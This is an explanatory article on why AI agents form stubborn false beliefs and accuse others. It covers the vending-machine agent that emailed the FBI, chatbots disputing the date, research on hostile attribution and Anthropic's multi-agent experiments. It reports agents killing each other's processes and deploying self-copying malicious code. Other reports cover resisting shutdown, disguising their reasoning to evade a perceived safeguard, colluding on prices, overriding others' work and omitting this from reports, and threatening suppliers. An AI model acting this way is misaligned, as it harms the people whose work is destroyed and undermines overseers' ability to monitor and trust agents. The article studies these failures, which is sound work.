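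The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer correct if the model had added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. The models, including the largest, did worse as the researchers added more errors to the history. The task was the same length in every case, so length alone can't explain the difference.

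By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Ignoring old answers works for a sum because all the numbers needed are still in the prompt. A shop agent can ignore its old complaints too, but it can't work out by reasoning whether the van has come since it last looked.

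Shortening the history also helped, which fits the GPT-4o mini result. Asking models to recheck their total every turn gave mixed results because the extra text filled the context window sooner and some models made new mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests to see whether this matters outside arithmetic. They judged that about 20 percent of failures looked similar in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 percent in WebShop (an online shopping test) and 48 percent in ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective.

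In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task to study what happens when instructions arrive in pieces. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse when they received the instructions over several turns than when they received them all at once. Giving them the same pieces as a single list preserved about 95 percent of the original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, offer a complete answer too soon and then rely on it too heavily. An agent that guesses the missing hour of a delivery does much the same thing.

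The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the rest. Their replies were 33 percent longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recalculate from complete information but doesn't stop it from guessing when some of it is missing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding reduces the drop considerably. If they are right, the 39 percent figure is weaker evidence about vending-machine agents, whose goal was clear from the start.

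A more direct test is to remove what the model has written and see what changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements padded to the original length, so almost all of the gain came from removing the content of the replies rather than shortening them.

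The average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would probably have changed on any second attempt. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Still, an agent's earlier messages clearly contain useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting all of them is a poor remedy. An edit's distance from the final request had almost no relation to its effect, which suggests that an old mistake can matter as much as a recent one.

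Unlike these conversations, an example in *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes an environment that kept contradicting the model. The agent used a small model to rewrite a summary of its situation after each step. In one run, the summary described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, although the environment repeatedly reported that the pot was empty. One update corrected the agent's location from the bathroom to the kitchen but left the mistake about the pot. The claim lasted through several more rewrites, became vague and finally disappeared, without the agent ever stating that the pot was empty. Choi and colleagues picked out this run afterwards, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do.

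Larger models have similar trouble. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, in which a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink. The agent spent many hours trying to find a special tea for the guard, but the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. This false belief came from the model's training, not from a misread signal. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game gets into many parts of the agent's context, such as its goals and summaries. This can "take a very long time to undo", and the agent may keep pursuing something impossible until then.

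A false belief is hard to correct partly because new evidence rarely mentions it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that something in their memory is no longer true. The best model scored 55.2 percent overall. Models often retrieved the newer information without acting on it, and struggled when a change in one fact should have cast doubt on another. For example, an email announcing that goods are in storage doesn't mention the agent's complaints about them, so the agent has to work out that the complaints were mistaken.

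### How current agents handle stock in transit

AutoVend, the October 2026 simulation by Shi and colleagues, is a useful test of whether newer agents still make the old mistake. Agents are told in their instructions that the supplier promises delivery in three days but goods may arrive earlier or later, and that they can't shelve goods that are still in transit. The daily report lists arrivals and delayed orders. Agents also have a notebook of up to 6,000 characters, which remains available when the program shortens the rest of their history.

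Five models had three runs each, and all 15 runs finished with more than their starting money. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program that accounted for outstanding orders and delivery times whenever it bought stock. GPT-6.1 Sol's final assets averaged about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program.

Shi and colleagues describe four failures in detail, and none involves a lasting belief that a delivery has failed. The closest is the Kimi K3 agent's rejected attempt to restock. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and treated that number as if it showed which products were available, but many of the units were not the products it wanted.

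The change may be due to better models, or just to telling the agent each morning what has arrived. Running these models without the daily list would be a simple way to find out, but nobody has done this yet.

Other false assumptions did persist after correction. On day 163 of one run, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests, each for four units of a product, when the warehouse had only three left. The simulator rejected all four, and the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same four requests again.

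## Why does the agent blame someone else instead of doubting itself?

An agent that is certain its business has closed still has to explain why $2 keeps leaving its account. If it doesn't consider that the closure may have failed, it can only conclude that someone else has been slow to cancel the fee or that someone is stealing. A short calculation shows how far this alone can push an agent towards an accusation.

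### How certainty makes theft look likely

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent has sent its closure notices and then sees further charges. If the closure took effect, there is a 0.001 chance that a thief is taking the fee every day and a 0.05 chance that a billing delay produces one more charge. The 0.05 chance halves with each further charge, because long delays are rarer than short ones. If the closure never took effect, the charges are certain to continue.

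After twelve charges, the weight of the billing delay has shrunk to:

0.05 × (1/2)^11 = 0.0000244

An agent that is certain of the closure compares only this with theft:

P(theft) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0000244) = 97.6%

An agent that is 99 percent sure must also include the 0.01 chance that it never closed the business:

P(theft) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.0000244 + 0.01) = 9.0%

| Charges since closure | Certain agent: theft | Certain agent: delay | 99% sure: theft | 99% sure: delay | 99% sure: never closed |
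|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 1.6% | 81.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 86.2% | 5.8% | 36.0% | 58.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 85.0% |
| 12 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 90.8% |

Both agents think theft is equally rare and see the same charges, but one has one percentage point more doubt about the closure. That agent never puts the probability of theft above about 9 percent, however long the charges continue. Theft can become the leading explanation only if an agent doubts its belief in the closure less than it suspects theft, which here means a doubt below about one in a thousand. A very suspicious agent could meet that condition, but so could one that has ordinary suspicions and is far too sure of its belief.

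The example makes the accusation look more reasonable than it was in the real case, because the agent that wrote to the FBI had probably paid most of its twelve fees before it announced the closure. If it paid four afterwards, even an agent that was sure of itself should have put the probability of theft at only 14 percent. Counting all twelve, as the agent later did, would raise that probability to 98 percent, but nothing in the published trace suggests that the agent weighed any probabilities.

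The example also assumes that a thief would take exactly the old daily fee. If only one thief in a hundred would do that, the probability of theft that the certain agent assigns after twelve charges falls from 98 to 29 percent. Two more charges would make theft the more likely explanation again, because each charge makes a billing delay less plausible and the agent has no third explanation.

### Two chatbots that got the year wrong

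The same pattern appears in a simpler setting, when a user corrects a chatbot that is wrong about the date. In February 2023, someone asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots in which Bing replied that the film would come out on December 16, 2022. Bing gave the current date as February 12, 2023, but concluded that the release was still in the future.

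Bing then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user pointed to the date on their phone, Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had changed its settings by accident. Both explanations were wrong, but neither accused anyone of bad intent. As the user persisted, Bing began accusing them of it, writing that they had "tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me", according to Upworthy. It also demanded an apology and, in a message quoted by NDTV, said the user had lost its trust and respect.

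Bing had the information it needed, since it had written the correct date itself. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* notes that Bing also gave the right date when users asked directly. The trouble seems to have started when Bing compared two dates wrongly and then defended the result. Fortune showed the messages to a Microsoft spokesperson, who replied that the company expected mistakes during the preview.

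A newer model did much the same in November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model insisted that the year was still 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first.

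Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025, but the model dismissed them as fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as saying that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

Better evidence of the correct date made Gemini 3's error worse. If the year is certainly 2024, someone who says it is 2025 may be confused, but someone who also produces a series of news articles from 2025 is more likely to be a forger. Each article should have made Gemini 3 less confident that it was 2024, but because the model treated the year as certain, each one made the supposed trick look more elaborate.

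Gemini 3 accepted the date and apologised once it could search the internet. Perhaps it trusted results it had fetched itself more than documents supplied by the person it suspected. But search does not always correct the mistake. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, quotes written reasoning in which the model took real search results for satire, a simulation or a test of its behaviour. It still nearly always arrived at a reasonable answer. It didn't accuse the user of deceit, probably because the surprising information came from a search engine and nobody was arguing with it.

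### What research on children adds

Psychologists have studied hostile attribution in people for more than forty years. Kenneth Dodge published an early experiment in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980) and returned to it in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). Half of the boys he studied were chronically aggressive, according to their teachers and classmates. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize and then took a break. He then heard a recording, which he believed was live, of a rival entering his room and wrecking the puzzle.

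In one version, the rival announced that he would mess up the puzzle. In another, he tried to help and dropped it by accident. In the third, before the crash, he only remarked on how much the boy had done. Dodge then left the boy alone with the rival's half-finished puzzle and filmed what he did.

| What the boy heard | Aggressive boys who retaliated | Other boys who retaliated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hostile intent | 47% | 40% |
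| Unclear intent | 20% | 7% |
| An accident | 0% | 0% |

The two groups differed mainly when the intent was unclear. When it was plainly hostile, boys with no record of aggression retaliated almost as often as the others. It is fairly ordinary to retaliate for a wrong one believes was deliberate, so an agent's angry reply to a supposed thief is weak evidence of an unusually hostile disposition.

More than 400 studies have since found a link between hostile attribution and aggression, though the link is moderate and does not appear everywhere. In a Brazilian study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds attributed hostile intent, but those who did were no more aggressive at six or seven. According to the study, a closed question about whether a character was mean may have prompted some of those answers. Testing a language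 model by asking whether a supplier is dishonest carries the same risk.

Nicki Crick and Dodge set out six steps between an event and a reaction in *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment* (1994). The steps fit the fee case reasonably well, though the published excerpts show only some of them.

| Step | Boy with the wrecked puzzle | Agent with the unexpected fee |
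|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the cues | Hears a crash | Sees that $2 has gone |
| 2. Interpret them | Thinks the rival did it on purpose | Calls the charge unauthorised |
| 3. Settle on a goal | Wants to get even | Wants its money back |
| 4. Think of responses | Could complain or wreck the other puzzle | Not visible |
| 5. Choose one | Decides that revenge is fair | Not visible |
| 6. Act | Wrecks the other puzzle | Emails the FBI |

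Some newer models write out their reasoning, which could fill in the fourth and fifth steps. But Wu and Shi cite earlier research showing that a model's stated reasons often differ from what drives its answer.

The fifth step matters because attributing hostility does not always lead to retaliation. Dodge describes depressed children who also assumed that others meant them harm, but who thought hitting back was a bad idea and preferred to withdraw. He also describes a threshold that a response must pass before a child acts on it. If no response passes, the child may lower the threshold and do something that seemed unacceptable earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shrinking deadlines look a little like this. Its threshold may have been low to begin with, since sending a threatening email in the simulation had no consequence for it except using up some simulated time.

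The agents differ from the boys Dodge studied in several ways. The boys had lost their puzzles and were unsure only about why, whereas the agents were wrong about whether anything had gone missing or ended. The bias in children is a lasting tendency, which Dodge traces to experiences such as physical abuse, harsh parenting and rejection by other children. But the same model can accuse someone in one run and nobody in the next. Dodge's account also includes a racing heart and a rise in testosterone, neither of which a language model has.

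Aggressive children were also better than others at recognising intent that really was hostile. Nobody has shown that agents prone to false accusations have the same advantage.

### What tests of language models have found

Most experiments on the models behind agents suggest that agents aren't unusually suspicious by default. Wu and Shi asked models to rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Gemma 4 12B, four recent Claude models and five older models from various companies all rated the doctor's wish to harm others lower than human participants did.

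A model might suspect malice but have learned not to mention it. Wu and Shi checked this in Gemma with probes, which are simple programs trained to read how strongly a model represents something internally. On a scale where 1 matches texts that state a wish to harm, the probe reading was 0.10 when the doctor reported the fraud inside his clinic, and the model's own rating was −0.02. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so they found no hidden suspicion of this kind. Adding a reason for the doctor to resent his colleague raised both measures by similar amounts. They could probe only this one fairly small model.

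*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested accusations more directly. Six agents from imaginary companies passed goods along a supply chain and filed reports. Another model, acting as auditor, read the reports to find where a fault had entered. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint, the auditor accused nobody. When one of the agents had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of cases for one set of agents and 62.6 percent for the other.

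An earlier version of the auditor's instructions stated that a fault had been introduced, and the auditor agreed in 62.3 and 83.3 percent of the cases where nothing was wrong and nobody had complained. Arslan set these results aside because they measure obedience to the prompt, which is reasonable when judging auditors. But they may be the most relevant results in the paper for an agent that has written "the business is closed" into its own context. The model usually found a fault when the prompt assumed there was one, even though it found nothing wrong when it was free to say so. However, the supposed faults were missing records or wrong quantities, so the results are evidence about blame but offer little evidence about malice.

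Arslan then deleted only the clause in which each agent named the step it suspected. With reports from GPT-4.1 mini agents, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent when the agents had named the wrong step, and fell from 70.5 to 55.7 percent when they had named the right one. The auditor had evidently relied on the stated conclusion even when the observations beside it pointed to a different step. An agent might rely on its own note that "the delivery failed" in the same way, although Arslan's auditor was reading other agents' conclusions.

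People often protect their self-image by blaming others, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same. The evidence is mixed. Arslan's agents at first seemed worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to another, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for how far each agent was from the fault. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of players rated their own share of the credit for successes and the blame for failures. Agents using Llama 3.3 70B favoured themselves less than people did, but they also chose the midpoint of the scale in 74 percent of trials, so some of this fairness may just come from avoiding a definite answer.

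Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, did find a self-protective effect. They wrote 200 accounts of failures that could equally have been the agent's fault or the result of something outside it, such as vague instructions. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent involved and once as an outside reviewer. The other party was a human user in half of the cases and another agent in the rest.

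In 5 to 29 percent of cases involving human users, the six models blamed outside causes when acting as the agent but blamed the agent when acting as the reviewer. In cases involving other agents, this happened 23 to 31 percent of the time. The difference is larger when the published categories are added up to show how often the models blamed something outside themselves for their own failures. They did so in 5 to 45 percent of cases involving a person and 55 to 68 percent of cases involving another agent. GPT-5.1 went from 5 to 55 percent.

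The two halves described different failures, which limits the comparison, but the results suggest that models accept blame more readily from users than from anyone else. This is relevant to agents that misjudge one another. It is unclear how models would treat a supplier, who is neither a user nor a fellow agent on the task. A model that blames vague instructions shifts responsibility without accusing anyone of bad intent.

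Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tested how agents behave once they believe someone is a threat. They split 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and repeatedly inserted statements about the other group into their context. Agents told that they felt physically threatened were more hostile than agents told that they didn't. The statements were the only source of the threat, so a belief in the context was enough to change the agents' behavior.

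One result from Abdurahman and colleagues counts against the idea that agents become more hostile by writing angry messages. Hateful language did not lead to more hateful language or hostile actions in the following hours, and hostility tended to fall over the three simulated days. In the vending-machine test, however, Haiku's threats against its supplier grew over time. The difference may come from the setting or the models. Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral models because they expected popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude to suppress hostility, but both accusers in the vending-machine test were Claude models.

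### Explanations that remain conjecture

False certainty may explain why an agent suspects someone, but not why it writes about "total legal destruction". Language models learn from human writing, including complaint letters, legal threats and posts about scams. Perhaps an agent that has written one formal complaint follows it with a harsher one because that is how such letters usually continue.

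*Unusually persistent complainants* (Lester, Wilson and colleagues, 2004) gives an idea of what that writing looks like. For the study, staff at six Australian ombudsman's offices, which handle unresolved complaints, described 52 people who had pursued a complaint with extraordinary persistence and 44 other complainants with broadly similar cases.

| Feature | Persistent complainants | Other complainants |
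|---|---:|---:|
| Misused legal terms | 42% | 2% |
| Put many words in capitals | 50% | 9% |
| Used overly dramatic expressions | 77% | 7% |
| Sought retribution, usually dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| Contacted at least one other agency | 77% | 21% |
| Changed the nature or grounds of the complaint | 31% | 0% |

The vending-machine emails closely resemble these complaints. The agent that wrote to the FBI also kept changing its complaint, and it cited a hacking law over a $2 charge. Lester and colleagues found that only the persistent group demanded public exposure and humiliation, like the campaign Haiku planned against its supplier. They also report that most of these traits were visible by the time a complaint reached the ombudsman, and often became more severe later.

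A model may also learn a distorted picture of why deliveries go missing from what people write about them. A customer who feels cheated may complain repeatedly, while one who finds the parcel behind the door has no reason to write. The model's training text would then describe many stolen orders and few late ones.

Nobody has tested any of this or traced the agents' emails to particular training texts, and Backlund and Petersson chose especially dramatic excerpts to publish. Other models presumably learned from similar material, but they expressed despair or asked for help when their deliveries seemed to fail. The letters therefore explain the tone of the accusations better than why these agents made any.

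The agent's role could also matter. A model told it owns a business might worry more about theft than one told it is a bookkeeper. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) describes a test in which models interpreted messages from cybercrime communities. The researchers avoided giving the models a security job because it might lead them to see too much malice, but they did not test this. Li and colleagues' results show that changing a model's role can change its judgement, so the worry is reasonable. But all the vending-machine agents had the same job, and most of the published failures contain no accusation.

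Getting no reply may also lead an agent to blame someone else. Petersson thought the agent in the FBI case became more extreme for this reason. Research on people offers some support. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, more aggressive adolescents attributed more hostile intent to ambiguous comments spoken in a neutral tone, but not to positive comments spoken in a less positive tone. This suggests that they fill gaps in the information with their own negative expectations, so a lack of information may matter more than mixed signals.

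An agent waiting for an answer has to guess at much of what is happening, but it can also invent explanations when it has an answer. Haiku's supplier evidently replied, but the agent called the reply evasive. The argument with Bing got worse with every correct answer the user gave.

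## Why did AI agents with conflicting orders take each other for saboteurs?

Unlike the agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI, the agents in Anthropic's software experiment of August 2026 had real opponents who were undoing their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth, where only one new version could replace it. Nobody told the agents about one another. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

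### A real obstruction with the wrong explanation

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and later finds a TypeScript program running in its place. It correctly concludes that someone removed its work deliberately, since somebody had to install the other program. But it is wrong about the reason, because the other agent was following an order much like its own.

In the fee case, the agent wrongly believed that its business had closed, and learning that it hadn't would have explained the charge. The Rust agent's program really is gone, so checking the facts again would not help. The agent needs to find out what the other agent's orders are.

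The agents had some evidence that they were dealing with colleagues who had different orders. One agent using Opus 4.6 knew that someone was trying to keep a TypeScript version running, and a saboteur would have little reason to build and look after a working replacement. The agent used this clue to plan a disguise, making its own program look like the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

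The agents also made their suspicions true by acting on them. Once one agent starts shutting down another's processes, the second really is being deliberately obstructed, and each exchange gives both agents better evidence of hostility. After the first few exchanges, the migration agents were right about the obstruction and wrong mainly about how it had begun. By contrast, the $2 fee stayed the same whatever the agent wrote to the FBI.

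The agents' similarity probably made matters worse. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of the code the same name. Three copies of one model could easily reach the same wrong conclusion at about the same time, leaving none of them to calm things down.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks two agents could cause a security incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". Even an agent that assumes the other is acting in good faith can't tell whether the other's orders outrank its own.

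### How the conflict escalated

The agents shut down one another's processes, then wrote programs to do so automatically. They disabled accounts, hid their own software under harmless-looking names and deployed malicious code, some of which could copy itself.

An agent can do some of these things without believing that it is being sabotaged. One Mythos Preview agent considered using its administrator rights to lock the other two out, and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless war of reinstallations that would leave the program unusable. It called the other agents colleagues, so it had not firmly concluded that they were saboteurs.

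An agent may start a conflict casually, while doing its own task. In *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents received tasks that needed something already in use, such as a locked file or a meeting room. Across 17 models and 268 situations, the agent completed its task and made the existing one fail in 44.5 percent of runs. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get a room for a client, then reported only that it had made the booking and sent the invitations. Another found that a running process had locked a file, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the lock.

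Neither agent accused anyone. Each treated the other task as clutter, although in 77.7 percent of runs with deliberate interference the agent had explicitly recognised the conflict. Xie and colleagues also audited runs in which such a takeover succeeded, and found that in 31.9 percent of them the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final answer.

The displaced tasks in these tests were mostly ordinary programs, which simply failed. If one had belonged to another agent, that agent would have seen its work stop suddenly and without explanation. It might reasonably have suspected an attack, even though the agent that displaced the task had hardly thought about it.

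### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, or every agent agreed to a solution, which counted as a truce. The remaining episodes ended without a resolution.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most runs settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 runs.

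That figure describes only how the runs ended. Before then, Mythos 5 quickly suspected sabotage, as the other models did. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The newer models seem better able to correct their suspicion, or at least to stop acting on it. They were also better at noticing a lying source in a separate test, so they had not simply become more trusting.

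In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They said so in text files or notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

This is a sensible way to end such a dispute, but Anthropic does not report how many truces followed it. The published excerpts also do not show whether the agents stopped because they recognised the conflict. An agent could stop because it was getting nowhere, and only then conclude that the other agent meant no harm.

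Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. That is plausible, but the newer models differ in many other ways too. A forum post about the research, also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the truces may come more from a trained habit than from a better understanding of the other agents.

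In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed a contest and agreed to keep whichever version performed best. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and it warned itself in its reasoning not to be "seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their orders.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) criticises this outcome because two of the three users lost what they had requested without having any say. The criticism is fair, but two users were going to be disappointed however the conflict ended. It was worse that none of the three could choose the language, since they might have preferred a slower version that their staff knew how to maintain. If the agents had asked for a human, the users could still have made that choice.

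### Would it have helped to know about the others?

Anthropic reports no comparison in which the agents knew from the start that two others had different orders, so the experiment can't show how much of the fighting came from not knowing this and how much from the conflicting orders themselves.

The closest available test, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), measured whether the finished code worked, not whether the agents attacked each other. Two coding agents received separate requests that required incompatible changes to the same code. A careful design could satisfy both requests, so these agents had an easier problem than the ones with three target languages. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on only some of the 85 pairs of requests, and six combinations of other models and agent programs on all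 85.

| Arrangement | Both requests met, Opus 4.8 | Both requests met, average of the other six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% |
| Told that another agent exists | 26% | 19% |
| Able to exchange messages | 20% | 24% |
| Messages, plus the other agent's request | 56% | 48% |
| Working one after the other | 54% | 60% |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 60% |

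Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. An agent that knows only that another is present still knows little about why its code keeps changing. The agents did much better when each also received the other's request word for word, but the instructions in that version also told them to solve both problems together, which may explain part of the gain.

Seeing the other agent's edits even made things worse. Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on the same code. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 15 percent of handovers when they couldn't see which edits the other had made, and in 30 percent when they could. The transcripts suggest that agents who saw the edits often compared them with their own request, took them for failed attempts to carry it out, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing feature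 and built on it.

These agents mistook a difference in orders for incompetence, while the agents in Anthropic's experiment mistook it for sabotage. In both cases, the agent judged someone else's work by its own instructions.

A general reminder to be considerate has only a modest effect. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent that the environment was shared and asking it to avoid affecting existing work, the rate of successful takeovers fell by about six percentage points, to 38.2 percent.

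Agents behaved much better in *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), where they knew about one another from the start and had a way to negotiate. Each agent had its own programming tasks and deadlines, but all needed time on the same machine. They bid for turns and could send private messages. Agents using newer models made lasting agreements and sometimes kept them even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Some also formed coalitions that shut others out.

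However, a scheduler controlled access to the machine, so no agent could take it by force. An agent that lost one round could also get a turn later, whereas the losers in Anthropic's experiment would never have their version used. Kumar and colleagues show that agents can share peacefully under these conditions, but it is unclear whether the negotiation or the scheduler contributed more.

### A fight that nobody planned

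Anthropic's researchers gave the agents both the contradictory orders and the full administrator rights that made the lockouts possible. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The percentages therefore describe how such conflicts develop, not how often they arise. All the agents were Claude models, and each run used three copies of the same one.

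Anthropic writes that something it saw in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't say what it was. It may have been an accident described two months earlier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty setup sometimes started them in the same folder, so they had to share files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service.

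Many of the agents shut down the others in their shared workspace and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised the names of their processes, launched decoys and wrote scripts to shut down duplicates. Nobody had given them contradictory orders, so sharing a workspace by mistake was enough to cause the conflict.

Some agents also wrongly assumed that an automated safeguard was reading their reasoning and killing their processes when it found certain keywords. They decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary" to avoid triggering it.

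These agents were changing their written reasoning to get past what they thought was a safeguard. This may be more worrying than the fighting, because people supervise agents partly by reading that reasoning. The mistake was also harder to correct than the one about the fee, because the agents' processes really were dying.

Anthropic found only one incident of this kind while monitoring most of its internal use of the model. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that conflicts could start more easily as companies train agents more intensively to complete their tasks. Overeager agents might then fight over smaller mistakes, even in settings designed for cooperation. The shared folder was one such mistake.

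Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also warns that agents trained to work together may become more willing to collude. Anthropic saw collusion in the same set of experiments as the migration conflict. It gave agents selling the same product a private channel and told them to maximise their own profits. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices.

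## Has this happened in live deployments?

Yes, though the best-known example, an email to the FBI, did not come from a live deployment. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* wrongly places the email in the shop that Claudius ran in Anthropic's office. Museum of Failure's *Anthropic Project Vend* calls it the "final straw" for that shop, after an episode in which Claudius insisted it was a man in a blue blazer. The email can't have followed that episode, because Backlund and Petersson published it in February 2025 and the blazer episode happened on April 1 of that year.

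The confusion probably started with CBS News, which used the name Claudius for both agents, although it mentioned the simulation. BGR adds that the developers, who check outgoing messages, blocked the email. Readers could easily conclude that a real business had nearly sent the police a false report.

Agents working with real people have mostly made milder accusations than the agents in the simulation did, but one publicly attacked a named person.

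### Half an hour without a reply

After the simulation, Andon Labs installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods by August 2025, and over 500 people had used them. The agents chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as chief executive.

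At some point, customers there were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff had to process by hand. For a while, the staff did not respond. At 7:09 p.m., the chief-executive agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in its reasoning that a payment task was blocked and that "labor" (presumably the staff) had not responded for more than 30 minutes. It called this silence "permanent". It then declared, mostly in capital letters and with rows of skulls and explosions, that nobody could restore the payment system and that the foundation of its "empire" had been destroyed.

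The agent wrote many similar passages during the delay. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs describes as practically meaningless.

Half an hour of silence in the evening is very weak evidence that a payment system has failed. The agent took "nobody has answered yet" to mean "nobody ever will", much as the agents in the simulation took "expected" to mean "arrived". But in the published excerpt it doesn't accuse the staff of withholding the refunds, accuse anyone else of breaking the system, or act against any of them. The case is therefore borderline, closer to despair than to grievance.

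Andon Labs ran the agent and quotes its reasoning directly, but the company shortened the excerpt and does not report how long the refunds took or how often such episodes occurred.

Andon Labs found that many models drift towards exaggerated language as they read their own messages and those of other agents. In extreme cases, the agents treated the situation as so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Messages between agents were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers.

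After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent wrote that this "could generate" more than $500 a month with zero risk, and promised a proposal within two hours. Although no one had yet researched the price of a membership, the chief executive repeated the figure without the "could" and called it an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

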